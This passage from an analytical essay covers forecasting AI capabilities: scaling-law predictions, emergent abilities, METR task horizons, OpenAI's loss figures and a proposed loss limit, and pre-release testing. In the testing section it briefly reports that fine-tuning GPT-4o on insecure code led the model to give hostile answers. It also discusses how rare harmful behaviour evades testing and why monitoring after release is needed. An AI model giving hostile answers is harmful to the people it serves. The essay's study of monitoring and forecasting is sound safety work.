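| Patel and colleagues, ten benchmarks in one run | 18 times the training steps | average error of 2.4 points |
| Lourie and colleagues, loss | 8 times the parameters | accurate after trying 256 settings per size |

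These results don't show which method is best, because the targets and the measures of error differ. GPT-4's forecast covered by far the longest range of compute, but OpenAI chose a benchmark on which small models already had some success.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

None of these methods is much help when every existing model still scores no better than chance. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed fine-tuning the existing models on the task, because fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a smaller scale than models that are only given examples in the prompt. They varied the amount of fine-tuning data and fitted a curve to estimate the scale at which models would start to beat chance without fine-tuning.

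They tested the idea on four benchmarks where larger models were already known to succeed, including MMLU and grade-school mathematics. In some cases they could correctly predict, from small models alone, whether a model with up to four times the compute would do better than guessing, even though the small models don't show the ability in ordinary tests. But fourfold is a short range, and the method needs an already defined task with training examples.

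Even a perfect forecast of the scale needed wouldn't give a date, because the date also depends on when someone pays for a model of that scale and whether better training methods make a smaller one sufficient.

### The record since 2025

A broad index should be easier to forecast than a single ability because, like the average loss, it hardly moves when one part changes suddenly. The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks and stayed close to its recent trend up to September 2026.

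Some of that regularity may come from what such an index measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed public benchmark results and argued that the main factor behind the scores is often a proxy for model size. If so, a smooth trend in an index partly reflects steady growth in model size and is little help in identifying which abilities are growing fastest.

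Particular abilities have improved less regularly. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported results on cyber tasks that were well above its earlier trends. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, found that progress on some benchmarks was faster than the typical expert had forecast. An index can stay on trend despite this if other abilities are improving more slowly.

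Sometimes a model becomes too capable for a test to measure reliably. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Once a model passes that point, this measure can't show whether progress is following the old trend, speeding up or slowing down.

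OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's own agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code, so a forecast of the average would have been a poor guide to either kind of work.

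### OpenAI's loss figures

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses of the company's main models on a fixed sample of internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At a loss of about 0.76, a model began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics.

If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model that did well at mathematics. These differences look small compared with the differences in what the models could do.

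Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects new abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. Ganguli and colleagues described a similar situation in 2022, in which developers can extrapolate a model's loss but can't predict which abilities will appear.

Pachocki also suggests that companies agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the 0.68 to 0.70 range is an extrapolation, not the proposed limit. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not set a first limit or a date.

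The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, in these figures, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The newer model was still far more capable, mainly because OpenAI had followed the initial training on text with training in step-by-step reasoning. Pachocki acknowledges that this kind of reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its loss. A limit based on the loss alone would therefore not have accounted for most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

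Mowshowitz also doubts that the falling loss necessarily caused the jump in mathematics, since many other things were improving at the same time. He reports a suspicion, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, but he thinks this unlikely. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which affects the loss and is one possible source of error.

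Comparisons between companies have the same problem, because each company uses its own tokens and test data. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model uses the same tokens as OpenAI's, so Microsoft avoided the problem by testing it on OpenAI's sample. Its loss was 0.819.

### Testing before release

A developer who knows the expected loss of the next model still has to test it to find out what it can do. Forecasts can help the developer decide which tests to prepare. If existing models are beginning to succeed at a dangerous task after fine-tuning, or follow expert solutions to it increasingly well, the developer should have a harder version of the test ready before the next training run ends. Otherwise the new model may exceed what the test can measure, as has happened with METR's tasks.

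Some abilities in small models appeared within 1,000 training steps, so a developer who tests only the finished model may have been running a system internally for weeks without knowing how capable it had become. Testing saved copies during training would reveal new abilities earlier. The developer should also repeat the tests after fine-tuning, since training GPT-4o on insecure code led it to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

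A single predicted score can give false confidence. Weather centres publish probabilities based on many runs, and a model developer could likewise publish a range that accounts for differences between random seeds and uncertainty in the fitted curve. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that they report average errors without such calibrated ranges.

Tests before release are unlikely to find rare behaviour, even when the testers know what to look for. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding it. A million conversations with the public would produce about ten cases. This is a reason to release a model to a small group first and to keep monitoring it afterwards.

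### Whether surprise is inevitable

Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who responded to OpenAI's figures by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. There is weaker evidence for the further claim, which people sometimes make, that these models will always be surprising.

Outsiders could hardly have made such predictions, because OpenAI hadn't published most of the losses. OpenAI's researchers had them, so Pachocki's admission that the abilities weren't clear in advance is better evidence that they were hard to predict. But he doesn't describe any systematic attempt to predict them, so the failure may partly reflect how little anyone tried. Researchers who have tried have had some success. OpenAI predicted most of GPT-4's results on programming problems, and Snell's group predicted some abilities when the available models still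 scored no better than chance.

People could also have found the causes of some past surprises earlier. GPT-2's training text contained French, although its developers thought they had removed it. Small versions of GPT-3 could do a little arithmetic, but the tests had too few questions to show it. In some of OpenAI's experiments on misalignment, an internal signal changed before the model's answers did. Developers of later models could check the training text, use more test questions and track internal signals.

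Forecasting methods can't predict an ability that nobody has imagined, because a forecaster can only predict the answer to a question that someone has asked. The number of possible questions has no limit, so better methods can reduce the number of surprises but not eliminate them.

Developers could measure how well they forecast a model's abilities by writing down their forecasts before each large training run and publishing them afterwards. If a company gave each of 50 abilities an 80% chance of appearing, about 40 should appear. It could also count the important abilities that appeared but were not on the list, and see whether that number falls from one model to the next.
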